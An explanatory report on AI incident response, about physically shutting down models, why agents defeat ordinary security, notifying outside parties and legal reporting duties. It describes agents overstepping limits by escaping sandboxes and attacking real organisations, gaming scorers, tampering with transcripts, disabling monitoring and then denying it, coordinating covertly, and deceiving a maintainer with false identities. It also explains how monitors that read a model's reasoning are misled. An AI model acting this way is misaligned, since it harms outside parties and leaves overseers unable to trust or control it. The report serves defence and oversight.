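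Network limits also can't stop someone from carrying out 2 terabytes on a portable drive that fits easily in a pocket. The limits are worth having only with guards, searches and a ban on personal devices. These measures protect the weights much better than the knowledge of how to train a model. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a brief conversation can be enough to pass on some of that knowledge.

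### Machines in someone else's building

An organisation that rents cloud machines can't send its own guard to unplug them. It may not know which building they are in, and the same server may also be running other customers' work. The provider is unlikely to cut power to that server, and shouldn't if it can stop only the organisation's virtual machines instead.

The customer normally stops its rented machines through an online account, but an agent might have stolen the credentials for that account. The provider can still help by suspending the whole account from its own side, using software that it controls and that the agent probably can't reach.

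The arrangement has to be in the contract before an emergency. The contract should give the customer a phone number that someone answers at any hour and a way to prove that a request to shut down a business is genuine. The simplest way is for the provider to call back on a number it already has. The contract should also say that the provider will suspend the machines and keep their memory and disks, because deleting the machines could destroy the evidence.

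It may be better not to use an ordinary cloud service for highly sensitive models. RAND considers a standard provider's data centre good enough for the physical security of SL2. At SL3, the machines that store weights can't be shared with other organisations, and RAND doubts that standard cloud services could meet the isolation requirements of SL4.

An organisation can physically control only its own machines and those of providers it has contracts with, so cutting the power can't undo what a system has already done on other machines. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger. Cutting the power is most useful early, when the evidence for doing it is weakest.

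### A model at three sites

Suppose a laboratory serves a model called Plover from three sites. Two are its own data halls, North and South. North has technicians on duty all night, but South has only a guard. The third site consists of virtual machines rented from a cloud provider.

At 2 a.m. the stopping tool lists Plover as off, but Plover's agents are still sending traffic. The incident commander no longer trusts the tool and decides to disconnect and power off all three sites, which the plan lets her order alone. She makes the calls herself, and each takes three minutes.

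| Call | Who | What they do | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | South's two on-call technicians | drive for 45 minutes, then enter together and switch off the hall | 03:00 |
| 02:03 | The cloud provider's emergency desk | verifies the request, blocks the account's traffic, then suspends its machines | traffic 02:23, machines 02:38 |
| 02:06 | South's guard | pulls the labelled outside cables | 02:16 |
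| 02:09 | North's technicians | pull the outside cables, then switch off the hall | cables 02:14, power 02:29 |
| 02:12 | The executive on call | hears what has happened and deals with customers | n/a |

Plover loses its last outside connection after 23 minutes, and full power-off takes an hour. At the rented site, "power-off" means only that Plover's virtual machines have stopped, because the physical servers keep running for other customers.

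The commander calls the slowest people first. Reversing the first four calls would keep South's hall on until 03:09 without changing the average finishing time. She should abandon this order if one site is clearly more dangerous. For example, if the logs showed Plover attacking another company from North, she should call the technicians there first. A second person making calls would help more than any change in the order.

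An engineer could shut South down much sooner by switching off the racks through its management network. The technicians should still go, because Plover's agents may have reached that network too and somebody needs to check in person that the machines are off.

South also keeps running for 44 minutes while disconnected. An engineer can use that time to save the memory of the machines that raised alerts. If Plover is doing no damage inside the hall, the commander can call the technicians on the road and tell them to leave the power on.

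## Why a system that reasons about its surroundings can defeat ordinary security

A circuit breaker cuts the power whoever or whatever is using it. Most other security measures work only if intruders behave more or less as expected, and security teams learned what to expect from people. Six of their usual assumptions can fail against an internal AI system:

- Attackers are few, and they get tired.
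- Unknown flaws are rare, and finding one takes a lot of time and money.
- A service that the organisation allows is harmless.
- Separate programs do not cooperate.
- The party under watch cannot change the watcher.
- Staff can tell when somebody is manipulating them.

These six assumptions are fair for most human intruders. The incidents of 2026 are evidence against all of them, though the evidence is stronger against some than others.

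### Many attempts and no fatigue

A lock that fails once in 10,000 attempts is good enough for most buildings, because a burglar who tries a hundred doors will probably give up or attract attention. But a laboratory can start 10,000 AI agents in an afternoon, and every one of them may try to get past the same security control, so that failure rate could let at least one through.

If each run has a chance p of getting out, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of n runs gets out is:

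1 − (1 − p)^n

The table uses an invented p of 1 in 10,000.

| Runs | Chance that at least one gets out |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% |

If a barrier fails once in 10,000 runs, the average number of escapes in 10,000 runs is one. Some batches of that size would have two or three escapes and others none, so the chance of at least one is 63 per cent rather than 100 per cent. To reduce that chance to 1 per cent, the laboratory would need a barrier that fails only once in a million runs.

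Real runs are not independent. Suppose the barrier is sound except in one batch in 10,000, which somebody misconfigures so that every run in it can get out. The average run is as safe as before, and the chance of any escape from a given batch falls from 63 per cent to 0.01 per cent. But when a batch is misconfigured, all 10,000 of its runs can get out at once.

Anthropic's records give a rough idea of how often this happens. In July 2026 the company searched about 141,000 records of hacking tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which a total of six runs, or about one in 23,500, attacked organisations. That search missed some records, and Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, involving one run. It then searched 481 million records of many kinds and found nothing else as serious. Seven runs in 481 million is a tiny share,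 but most of the others presumably had no route to the internet.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found a much higher rate in a single test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models on two simulated computer networks, which the agents had to break into. In 10 of those runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two in a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This implies that the 10 runs were 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs and 1 of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs, with none among the 44 runs of the other five models.

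AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking, so none of them escaped containment. Its figures describe what the agents did with that access under unusual conditions. AISI does not claim to know how often the same thing would happen elsewhere.

AI agents can persist at a task for many hours. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up on a task, and that the longer an agent could keep reasoning, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and join the message board. Limiting run length therefore probably improves containment, but a laboratory learns less from a short test about what a persistent model can do, which is often what it wants to know.

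### Unknown flaws used on trivial errands

Human attackers tend to save a flaw that nobody else knows about for an important target, because using the flaw may reveal it. Most attackers use published flaws and stolen passwords instead, and an organisation that updates its software promptly will stop many of them.

OpenAI's agents had no such reason to be sparing. Between 26 June and 13 July, they used at least four previously unknown flaws in the package store alone to get better marks in a test. The flaws were in how the store renewed access tokens, fetched outside content, kept copies of software images and processed one kind of package. Such attacks may have become cheap, so defenders can no longer assume that an unimportant system is safe from them.

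Updating software is still worthwhile, because on 19 July agents took over a machine through a flaw that was already public, though Anthropic's models needed no flaw to reach the internet. Defenders can use the same ability to find flaws, as OpenAI now does, but they have to find a flaw before the agents do, and for bought-in software the supplier may have to make the repair.

### What an allowed service can do to three good layers

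Security staff usually decide whether to allow a service by asking what people use it for, but an agent that is stuck on a task may try everything the service can do. OpenAI's package store could fetch things from outside and hold text, so agents used it to connect to the outside and to leave messages for each other. AISI gave agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had not expected them to use it against real people. One agent used it to try to insert malicious code into a public software project on the code-sharing site GitHub.

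A shared service can also cancel most of the benefit of having several layers of defence. Suppose three layers each fail 1 per cent of the time, independently. All three fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or once in a million. Now suppose all three allow traffic from a shared service that fails once in a thousand. An agent can get out if the service fails or if all three layers fail, so the chance that it can get out is about 0.001 + 0.000001, which is about a thousand times the chance with the three layers alone.

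| Arrangement (invented figures) | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Three independent layers | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Three layers and a shared service that fails once in 1,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Four layers and the same shared service | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Three layers and a shared service that fails once in 10,000 | about 1 in 9,900 |

The fourth layer adds almost no protection, while improving the shared service makes the arrangement nearly ten times stronger. A security team that can fund only one project should therefore improve the service.

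If these were the chances for a single run, three clean layers would give a 1 per cent chance of at least one escape over 10,000 independent runs. With the weaker shared service, an escape would be almost certain.

The million-to-one figure is itself optimistic, because layers can depend on one another in less visible ways. One administrator account may control two of them, or the same engineer may have made the same mistake in both. The team can check each pair of layers for a single theft, error or faulty update that would defeat both, and should count any such pair as one layer.

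### Separate runs that work together

OpenAI intended the agents in its July hacking test to work alone. METR sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days to study how roughly 1,200 of them came to share a message board and roughly 700 came to join the attack on Hugging Face. The researchers had 1.2 million entries from the board and about 1,300 transcripts, which record an agent's reasoning and actions. OpenAI set the scope of the study and could remove confidential details, but METR is satisfied that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions without saying so.

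METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began. Only about a fifth were taking part when one agent showed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server, but within hours the share had risen to more than 90 per cent.

Because the agents worked together, stopping the one that started the main message board would have made little difference once it had handed its notes to another agent. The first agent had a task it could not solve and a limited budget. When a newer agent arrived with the same task and more budget, the first agent gave it the notes. The newer agent then issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. METR picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that could be traced to the newer agent.

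Some agents also agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the others. Defenders normally rely on self-interest to keep intruders away, since a thief who expects to be caught will usually not try. The prospect of being caught does not deter a group of agents in which one run can accept failure to help several hundred others.

The group had limits. Agents duplicated work and sometimes fell into conflict, and METR never saw them find a general way to fool the scorer. The agents believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had taken a shortcut, and they attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how to get around this check. OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers they had already worked out.

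At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment, and activity on the message board fell sharply. METR does not know why they stopped. For anyone planning a response, this suggests that stopping most of a group at once can disrupt its work in a way that stopping agents one at a time would not.

OpenAI trains its models to share work through an official tool, and believes that the habit of sharing carried over to situations where the tool was switched off. In one of the training runs behind the main July model, serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. The overall rate stayed roughly constant, so a monitor that only counted messages would have shown nothing unusual.

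Agents do not always cooperate. At AISI, an agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. In Anthropic's four incidents, the agents worked alone and Anthropic found no coordination. The difference may come from the models' training or from whether the agents had somewhere to leave messages.

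### Watchers that the watched can influence

A transcript of an agent's actions is less reliable if the agent can edit it. METR found that at least 20 per cent of the OpenAI agents it studied showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7 per cent succeeded in places. In those cases the transcript shows one command while the machine ran another. All the examples METR found were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was always to fool the automatic scorer, never a person.

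These findings seem to conflict with OpenAI's statement that no attempt it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors saw. Both could be true if the logs accurately recorded output that was already false when it reached them. Protecting the logs from later changes then wouldn't be enough, which is another reason to compare transcripts with network logs.

METR had a related problem. It used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and the same model ran about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. These readers often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. METR did not catch them lying, but it was not confident that it would have caught them if they had.

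A system can defeat a monitor without tampering with it if the monitor relies on the system's own reasoning. Anthropic tested whether a new monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have caught past incidents. It missed the most serious of the three that Anthropic had studied in depth, because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that the targets were simulated and nobody was being harmed. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught this behaviour. One precaution would be to give a second monitor only the actions and network traffic, so that the model's reasoning couldn't mislead it. This monitor would probably raise more false alarms, since it also wouldn't see innocent explanations.

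Agents may also have legitimate access to the monitoring. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the OpenAI agents that weakened their own monitoring in early October were doing routine coding work and took their instructions as permission, and one then denied weakening it.

Even a monitor that the AI system has not tampered with may report too late. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for customers who build on its models, warns that an action may be complete before the monitoring identifies it. A control that blocks the most damaging actions before they are reviewed is worth the interruptions it causes.

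### Manipulating the people in charge

Security training teaches staff to notice signs of deception such as a caller in too much of a hurry or an email with a slightly wrong address. The AISI incident shows that an agent may use far more elaborate deception without being instructed to deceive. After proposing its malicious code to the public software project, the agent researched the project's maintainers. It created several false identities and used them to press one of the maintainers to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name.

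The maintainer refused. Separately, a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage. Ordinary caution worked, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it judged that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on people being alert. The activity began on 25 July, but AISI's own staff did not learn of it until 28 July, when a general security monitor detected data leaving through an anonymity network. They stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour.

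A laboratory's responders could face similar pressure from inside. Suppose a responder receives a chat message from a research manager's account, asking her to restore a credential because an important run will otherwise fail. An agent with access to that account could have written it. She can telephone the manager on a known number, so that she doesn't have to judge whether the message sounds genuine. The response plan can also forbid anyone to relax containment because of a written message alone. Requests to tighten containment need less checking because a false one does less harm, though a long series of them would wear people out.

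Staff also make mistakes when nobody is deceiving them. Anthropic's automated monitors flagged training tasks that rewarded cheating, but human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false positives, so flawed tasks stayed in use for longer. In spring 2026 Anthropic was creating training tasks faster than it could check them. When it stopped all changes for about a month, it flagged more than 10 per cent of the tasks in its main training mix as faulty. An overworked reviewer is probably easier to get past than a gullible one, and an agent could overwork a reviewer unintentionally by producing thousands of odd but harmless events.

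### Real systems taken for simulated ones

The three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July involved hacking exercises with fictional targets. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfigured boundary gave them access. None of the instructions specified which systems were in scope.

Three models responded in different ways:

| Model | What it did | How it treated the signs that the target was real |
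|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Kept describing its surroundings as a simulation |
| An internal research model | Broke into accounts belonging to outsiders | Decided it was on a copy of the internet, then realised its mistake and stopped |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target | Recognised that the company was real and assumed it was part of the exercise |

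In July Anthropic described these cases as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe that their targets were simulated. It has since withdrawn much of that explanation. Its researchers restarted the Mythos 5 run from various points and edited the evidence to make the surroundings look more real. The model mentioned possible harm more readily, but its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when given unambiguous proof that the surroundings were real. Copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the preceding history were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

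Anthropic now sees two faults, biased reasoning and recklessness. It also concedes that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on what the model said about them. Specialists with full access to the model's reasoning at first accepted its account of itself, and a security responder under time pressure is likely to do no better.

The internal model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it continued the attack in most repeated runs. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. A clear statement of what is in scope might therefore have helped with Opus 4.7, but would be less certain to help with Mythos 5.

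### How far containment can go

These incidents can be read as ordinary failures of configuration and privilege. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. AISI deliberately allowed internet access, gave no instruction about what to avoid there and had no monitor designed to watch the test live. OpenAI gave its agents a shared credential and a service with a path to the outside. In tests run by Trajectory Labs, agents reached the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. A competent auditor could have criticised any of the arrangements at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI beforehand. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were publicity stunts to show off powerful products.

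On this view, the remedy is careful security, and there are good reasons to agree. In the AISI incident, no agent tried to break out of its sandbox, and routine caution stopped the worst attempts. Even at OpenAI, the message board did not depend on a flaw in May, and the credentials that gave agents their first access to Hugging Face were already exposed on the internet.

Even if careful security would have prevented each past incident, it may not prevent the next. Almost any breach looks like carelessness afterwards, and careful organisations had already tried to prevent these. OpenAI's test had a sandbox, restricted network access and monitoring, and agents still got round the repairs made in early July. Anthropic's security effort in the spring missed its outside tests. Configurations also change every week, and with thousands of runs, an agent looking for a mistake is likely to find even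 a brief one.

The opposing view is that containment loses its value as models become more capable, so safety has to depend more on the model's own conduct. Anthropic treats that conduct as a last safeguard: "Claude should behave appropriately when other layers fail."

The most encouraging evidence for this comes from OpenAI. After the July incident, it built a test of how often a model tries to compromise out-of-bounds infrastructure during the hacking exercise. Such attempts could fall more than a hundredfold when the model has the instructions and tooling OpenAI uses in its products, rather than the sparse instructions it gives research models. In the earlier calculation, a hundredfold reduction would lower the chance of at least one escape in 10,000 runs from 63 per cent to 1 per cent.

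OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and its report attributes the improvement to the tooling of ChatGPT in one place and of Codex, its coding product, in another. Escapes may also have fallen less than attempts, because the attempts that remain may be the most determined ones. Instructions alone had already failed once, in July, when agents were told to use only one specified weakness in their target. METR found that they discussed this rule at length and went to enormous effort to get round it. The product instructions are broader and come with tools that limit what the model can do, which may explain why they work better.

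Training can also improve conduct. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes work with Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The two organisations trained two models to reason about a set of rules against scheming before acting. Covert actions, meaning deliberate withholding or distortion of relevant information, fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent of cases in one model and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in the other. Rare but serious failures remained, and the models may have behaved better partly because they recognised that they were being tested.

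In a simulated copy of Anthropic's worst incident, its Mythos 5 model was willing to do something severely harmful about 80 per cent of the time. Two of its newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time, which is still alarming. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so nobody can be sure how they would behave in a real incident.

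The strongest objection to relying on a model's conduct is that every copy has the same weights, so good conduct is a single layer of protection that all the runs share. If something in the task or the surroundings leads one copy astray, it may well do the same to the others, as the 90 per cent of agents that joined the July attack suggest. Conduct is also hard to inspect. An engineer can test whether a firewall blocks a connection, but Anthropic's tests before release did not detect misalignment this severe in Mythos 5. AISI concluded that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

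How much a security team can rely on a system's good behaviour, rather than on containment, depends on the stage of development. A fully trained product with full instructions and restricted tools gives some reason to expect good behaviour. A research model in the middle of training gives much less, and a hacking test with the safeguards off deliberately removes many of the restraints, so containment has to be strongest in those cases. Once responders suspect a system, they should plan as if its good behaviour had already failed as a safeguard.

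In the longer run, the hundredfold result is too large to ignore, so a laboratory that uses bare instructions in its tests could at least add a clear statement of the limits, unless that would make the test worthless. Anthropic now advises partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If a model is told it has no access and then finds that it does, it may conclude that the internet it has reached is not real.

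Supporters of either reading should also agree on checking that a task can be solved before giving it to a model. The creators of OpenAI's July test estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets were impossible to exploit in the intended way, and those tasks were a major reason agents left their sandboxes. A mistake in some of AISI's instructions led agents to think that no permitted solution existed. The check needs no new security technology, and AISI and Anthropic have both adopted it. It won't prevent every case, because some of AISI's agents went beyond what was permitted even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

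## Whom to tell outside the organisation

An organisation's own security staff are not enough in any of four situations:

- The system has touched another party's machines, accounts or data. This includes using a login that somebody left exposed online.
- The weights may have left, and a copy may be running on somebody else's hardware.
- Nobody can say for certain that the system has stopped, for example because it created accounts on outside services.
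- The law requires a report.

### The order of the calls

The organisation should first tell the people who can still prevent harm, then those who mainly need a record of it. The times below are suggestions, and a legal deadline may require telling a regulator sooner.

| Whom to tell | What they can do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Affected parties | change credentials, block access, save their logs | within an hour of finding signs of contact |
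| Cloud and software suppliers | suspend machines and accounts, repair flaws | the same day, or at once if a copy may be running on their hardware |
| Outside investigators | add skilled staff, check the organisation's account of events | the first day or two |
| Government cyber agencies and AI institutes | verify the problem, warn others, reach victims who don't answer | the first day, or at once if the system can't be stopped |
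| Police | seize machines, compel evidence, pursue a person | at once if somebody may have taken the weights |
| Regulators | enforce legal duties | by the legal deadline |
| The public | change their own credentials, report odd activity | once the affected parties have had a chance to protect themselves |

To start work, an affected party needs only to know which accounts and machines the system touched and when, which credentials to change, and a phone number that somebody answers at night. It is best to telephone. OpenAI says that by 12 July its agents held every type of token for Hugging Face's internal messaging platform, so they might have been able to read a warning sent there.

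The affected party isn't always obvious. One of OpenAI's agents broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service, but Modal's own platform was not breached. A developer in this position may have to ask the platform to pass the warning on to its customer. In updates to its first public disclosure, OpenAI (2026) also listed four accounts on four outside services that agents had entered with exposed credentials during the incident. The agents used one account as a relay and another for storage, and only read from the other two. OpenAI said it would notify the owners of the services directly.

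Telling a software supplier about a flaw mainly protects the supplier's other customers. On 6 July OpenAI reported a flaw to JFrog, which makes the software behind the package store. Agents were back on the internet two days later by another route. OpenAI later helped JFrog reproduce the flaws and test the repairs.

If the weights have left the organisation, cloud companies become more important. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) suggests that these companies watch their machines for signs of an AI system copying itself, and cut off the hardware it needs. A provider that has no contract with the developer will want evidence before it cuts off a paying customer. Digital fingerprints of the weight files would help the provider search for copies, although a thief could defeat them by altering the files slightly.

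OpenAI brought in CrowdStrike, a security company, to assist its lawyers, and METR and Redwood Research, which studied the agents' behaviour and published their findings. Work done for lawyers can often stay confidential, so an organisation that wants outsiders to believe its account needs at least one investigator who is free to publish. Agreeing terms in advance saves time in an emergency. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November OpenAI signed agreements giving Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to internal models and systems. The agreements are for evaluations, but people who already know the systems could probably start an investigation sooner.

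Police are most useful when a person has taken something or when somebody has to seize a machine. Hugging Face reported the July attack to law enforcement before anyone knew that an OpenAI test had caused it. After OpenAI came forward, The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* said it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw the complaint. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent.

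### How OpenAI and Hugging Face matched their evidence

Hugging Face did not know which model had powered the attack when it published its notice on 16 July. It had already revoked the credentials it knew about and hired forensic specialists, and it advised users to change their access tokens. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer the next day, when neither company yet had a reason to compare evidence.

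The two companies made the match on 20 July, when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the credentials in its own agents' files and both recognised the same storage account and package store in their evidence. OpenAI didn't have to know that its agents were responsible before getting in touch, because finding somebody else's working credentials is reason enough to call the owner.

The four days between the notice and the match probably did Hugging Face little harm, because the attack had ended on 13 July. The delay may have harmed OpenAI more. If Hugging Face had already found the package store's address by 17 July and had mentioned it when OpenAI called, OpenAI could have stopped the hacking tests two days before its agents took over a research cluster. This is a guess, because nobody has said when Hugging Face found the address. Still, a company that has been attacked could reasonably send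 its customers a private list of the addresses and accounts it saw, and ask whether they recognise any.

There was an earlier chance to warn Hugging Face on 26 May, when agents used six exposed tokens that belonged to the platform's users. With a warning then, Hugging Face would have known that agents were collecting its users' tokens from the open web, and it might have searched its own public pages for more. The 14 tokens that agents found on 10 July were in a public dataset on Hugging Face. However, OpenAI may not have noticed the May activity at the time, and the 14 tokens may not have been there yet.

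Hugging Face also had trouble using commercial AI models to analyse the more than 17,000 events it had recorded. The providers' safeguards blocked its requests because the material looked like an attack. It instead ran GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and Hugging Face did not have to send the stolen credentials in the log to another company. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders less restricted access to its models. A developer whose system has caused a breach could offer such access in the first call.

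### Eighty-eight days in Australia

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public files. The agent was an internal one without the usual public safeguards, and it had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed.

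| Stage | Dates in 2026 (Australian time) | Length |
|---|---|---|
| From the break-in to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | up to 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email | 12 August to 10 September | at least 29 days |
| From the email to its first reader | 10 to 11 September | 1.5 days |
| From its first reader to the site going offline | 11 to 15 September | 4 days |

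(The first public accounts were less exact. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) dates the break-in to 18 July.)

OpenAI sent its email at 2.42 am to an address where Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, takes security tips from the public. *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* (Tom's Hardware) reports that staff checked the inbox once a day and that it tended to attract hoaxes. The minister responsible admitted that the agency could manage the inbox better. But the agency accounted for less than six days of the 88-day delay. Once its staff had confirmed the flaw, they told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency, and took the site offline the same day.

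OpenAI found the break-in while reviewing billions of old runs, which explains the 54 days before the discovery better than the 29 days after it. A review that large presumably produces a long queue of findings. Staff should deal first with those that involve an outside victim, especially if the victim hasn't noticed. Hugging Face had detected its attacker itself and was already repairing its systems, but Services Australia could do nothing until somebody told it.

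As far as is known, the delay did little direct damage. The government said the agent had accessed no personal information, and Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, described the data as "not particularly sensitive". Nothing published suggests that anyone else used the flaw, but it stayed open for more than a month after OpenAI recorded it. Services Australia also had to check OpenAI's account against logs that were three months old. According to KBIA, the government was not confident that it knew what the agent had done until a briefing on 22 September, 12 days after the email.

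The political damage was much greater. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had taken "way too long", and announced an inquiry that would consider criminal charges. Some of this would have happened anyway, because the government believed it was the first time an AI agent had broken into its systems. But much of the complaint was about how late OpenAI gave notice and how it did so, and the company could have avoided both problems with a phone call in August.

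Services Australia rated the incident as low impact and handled it as an ordinary software flaw. Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it only on 19 September, after a member of the minister's staff asked whether anyone had told it. A security team asks how the agent got in and whether it is still there, but an AI institute might also have asked whether the same model had done this to anyone else.

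### What the law requires

Laboratories now have reporting duties written specifically for AI incidents, but these mostly cover very severe harm. The table shows the duties as of December 2026.

| | What triggers a report | Deadline | Does it cover internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | a "critical safety incident", explained below | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | yes, the model need not have been released |
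| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | a safety incident, in nearly the same terms as California | 72 hours | probably, for the same reason |
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | a "serious incident", such as a death or major disruption of infrastructure | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | uncertain if the model has never been on the market |

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, which developers report to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

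- Somebody gains unauthorised access to the weights, changes them or takes them, and this leads to death or injury.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The law sets the bar for such a risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that catastrophe has become materially more likely.

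Developers of the largest models must also regularly send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Zhang and colleagues describe the RAISE Act as nearly identical to SB 53 but stricter in places. Repeated violations of RAISE can cost up to $3 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million in California.

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but following it is one way to show compliance with the Act. The Code sets a deadline of two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the loss of model weights, 10 days for deaths, and 15 days for other serious harms.

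Most of the Act's duties for such models apply only if the model is on the European market. The Act's preamble excludes a company's own model if it serves purely internal purposes, isn't essential to a product for others and doesn't affect anyone's rights. A research prototype that breaks into another company might fail the last condition, but this is untested. The July incident would be a difficult case, because one of the two models involved was on sale and the other was never meant for release.

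On the published facts, neither the Hugging Face breach nor the Medicare breach clearly met California's definition. Nobody was hurt, and no published estimate of the damage comes near $1 billion. The events in July could arguably count as the fourth kind of incident, since some agents tampered with their transcripts, but they seem to have been trying to fool a scorer. A laboratory that contacted outsiders only when SB 53 required it might therefore have told nobody in either case.

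The deadlines are still a useful comparison. If OpenAI had treated 12 August as the day it discovered the Medicare breach, New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 15 August, the Code's five-day deadline on 17 August and California's 15-day deadline on 27 August. The email went out two weeks after the California deadline.

Older laws may apply too. A company that has lost personal data usually has to notify a data protection authority, in Europe within 72 hours of learning of the loss. Its contracts may also require it to notify its customers. If the developer keeps quiet, the affected company can't meet these duties because it doesn't know it has anything to report.

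### Who can order a shutdown

If a laboratory refuses to switch off a model, or can't decide whether to, a public authority might want to order it to do so. Few governments have a legal power designed for this.

The European Commission comes closest to being an outside body that can stop a dangerous system. Since August 2026 it has been able to ask a developer to restrict a general-purpose model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it, and to fine a developer that doesn't comply. This power over products could take a model away from European customers, but it was not designed to stop a training run in California within the hour.

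SB 53 and the RAISE Act rely on published safety plans, incident reports and fines, and neither gives officials a way to shut down an AI system. A court can order a company to stop doing something, and California is seeking court-ordered changes in its lawsuit against OpenAI. But an AI agent can act faster than a court can issue even an urgent order.

Governments can act faster on systems they run themselves. Services Australia needed nobody's permission to take its own site offline. Zhang and colleagues report that Chinese regulators moved quickly in early 2026 to restrict OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, at state-owned companies and government agencies over data security concerns.

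The most direct American power is only a proposal. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which a Democrat and a Republican in Congress introduced on 23 July. The bill would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. Developers would also have to report a short list of events, such as 10 or more deaths or $100 million of damage, but only if they happened outside "structured testing". The sponsors cited the Hugging Face breach as an example of the danger, but the bill would probably not have required OpenAI to report it, because it happened during a structured test.

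Such an order would be limited by the laboratory's own ability to carry it out. If an official had ordered OpenAI to shut down the suspect model family on 20 July, the official would still have had to wait for staff to find every job using it.

### What governments could prepare

In July 2025, a year before the breach, Somani and colleagues warned that there were no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Governments and developers did not agree on the warning signs, and detection depended largely on the developers' own tests and monitoring.

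The main recommendations to governments were to agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, consider mandatory reporting, and protect employees who disclose dangers. Other recommendations to governments were to track computing resources and share information more widely. The recommendations to developers were to have clear escalation procedures, regular exercises, and quick, flexible containment measures.

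Governments have made the most progress on mandatory reporting, but the thresholds are still poor. A legal duty that begins at death or injury does not cover an agent that is loose on the internet and has so far hurt no one. The Australian messages, for example, show that the news took nine days to get from an agency's inbox to the prime minister's office, through officials who each had to judge for themselves how serious it was.

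The proposal by Zhang and colleagues, which first appeared in 2025, follows the four phases of China's emergency law: prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. Its central idea is that developers should commit in advance to specific safeguards once a model reaches a given level of dangerous capability. Developers and the authorities would have direct channels in place before an emergency, and during one a company could call on outside experts who had already been vetted. Afterwards the company would hold a review to find causes without assigning blame.

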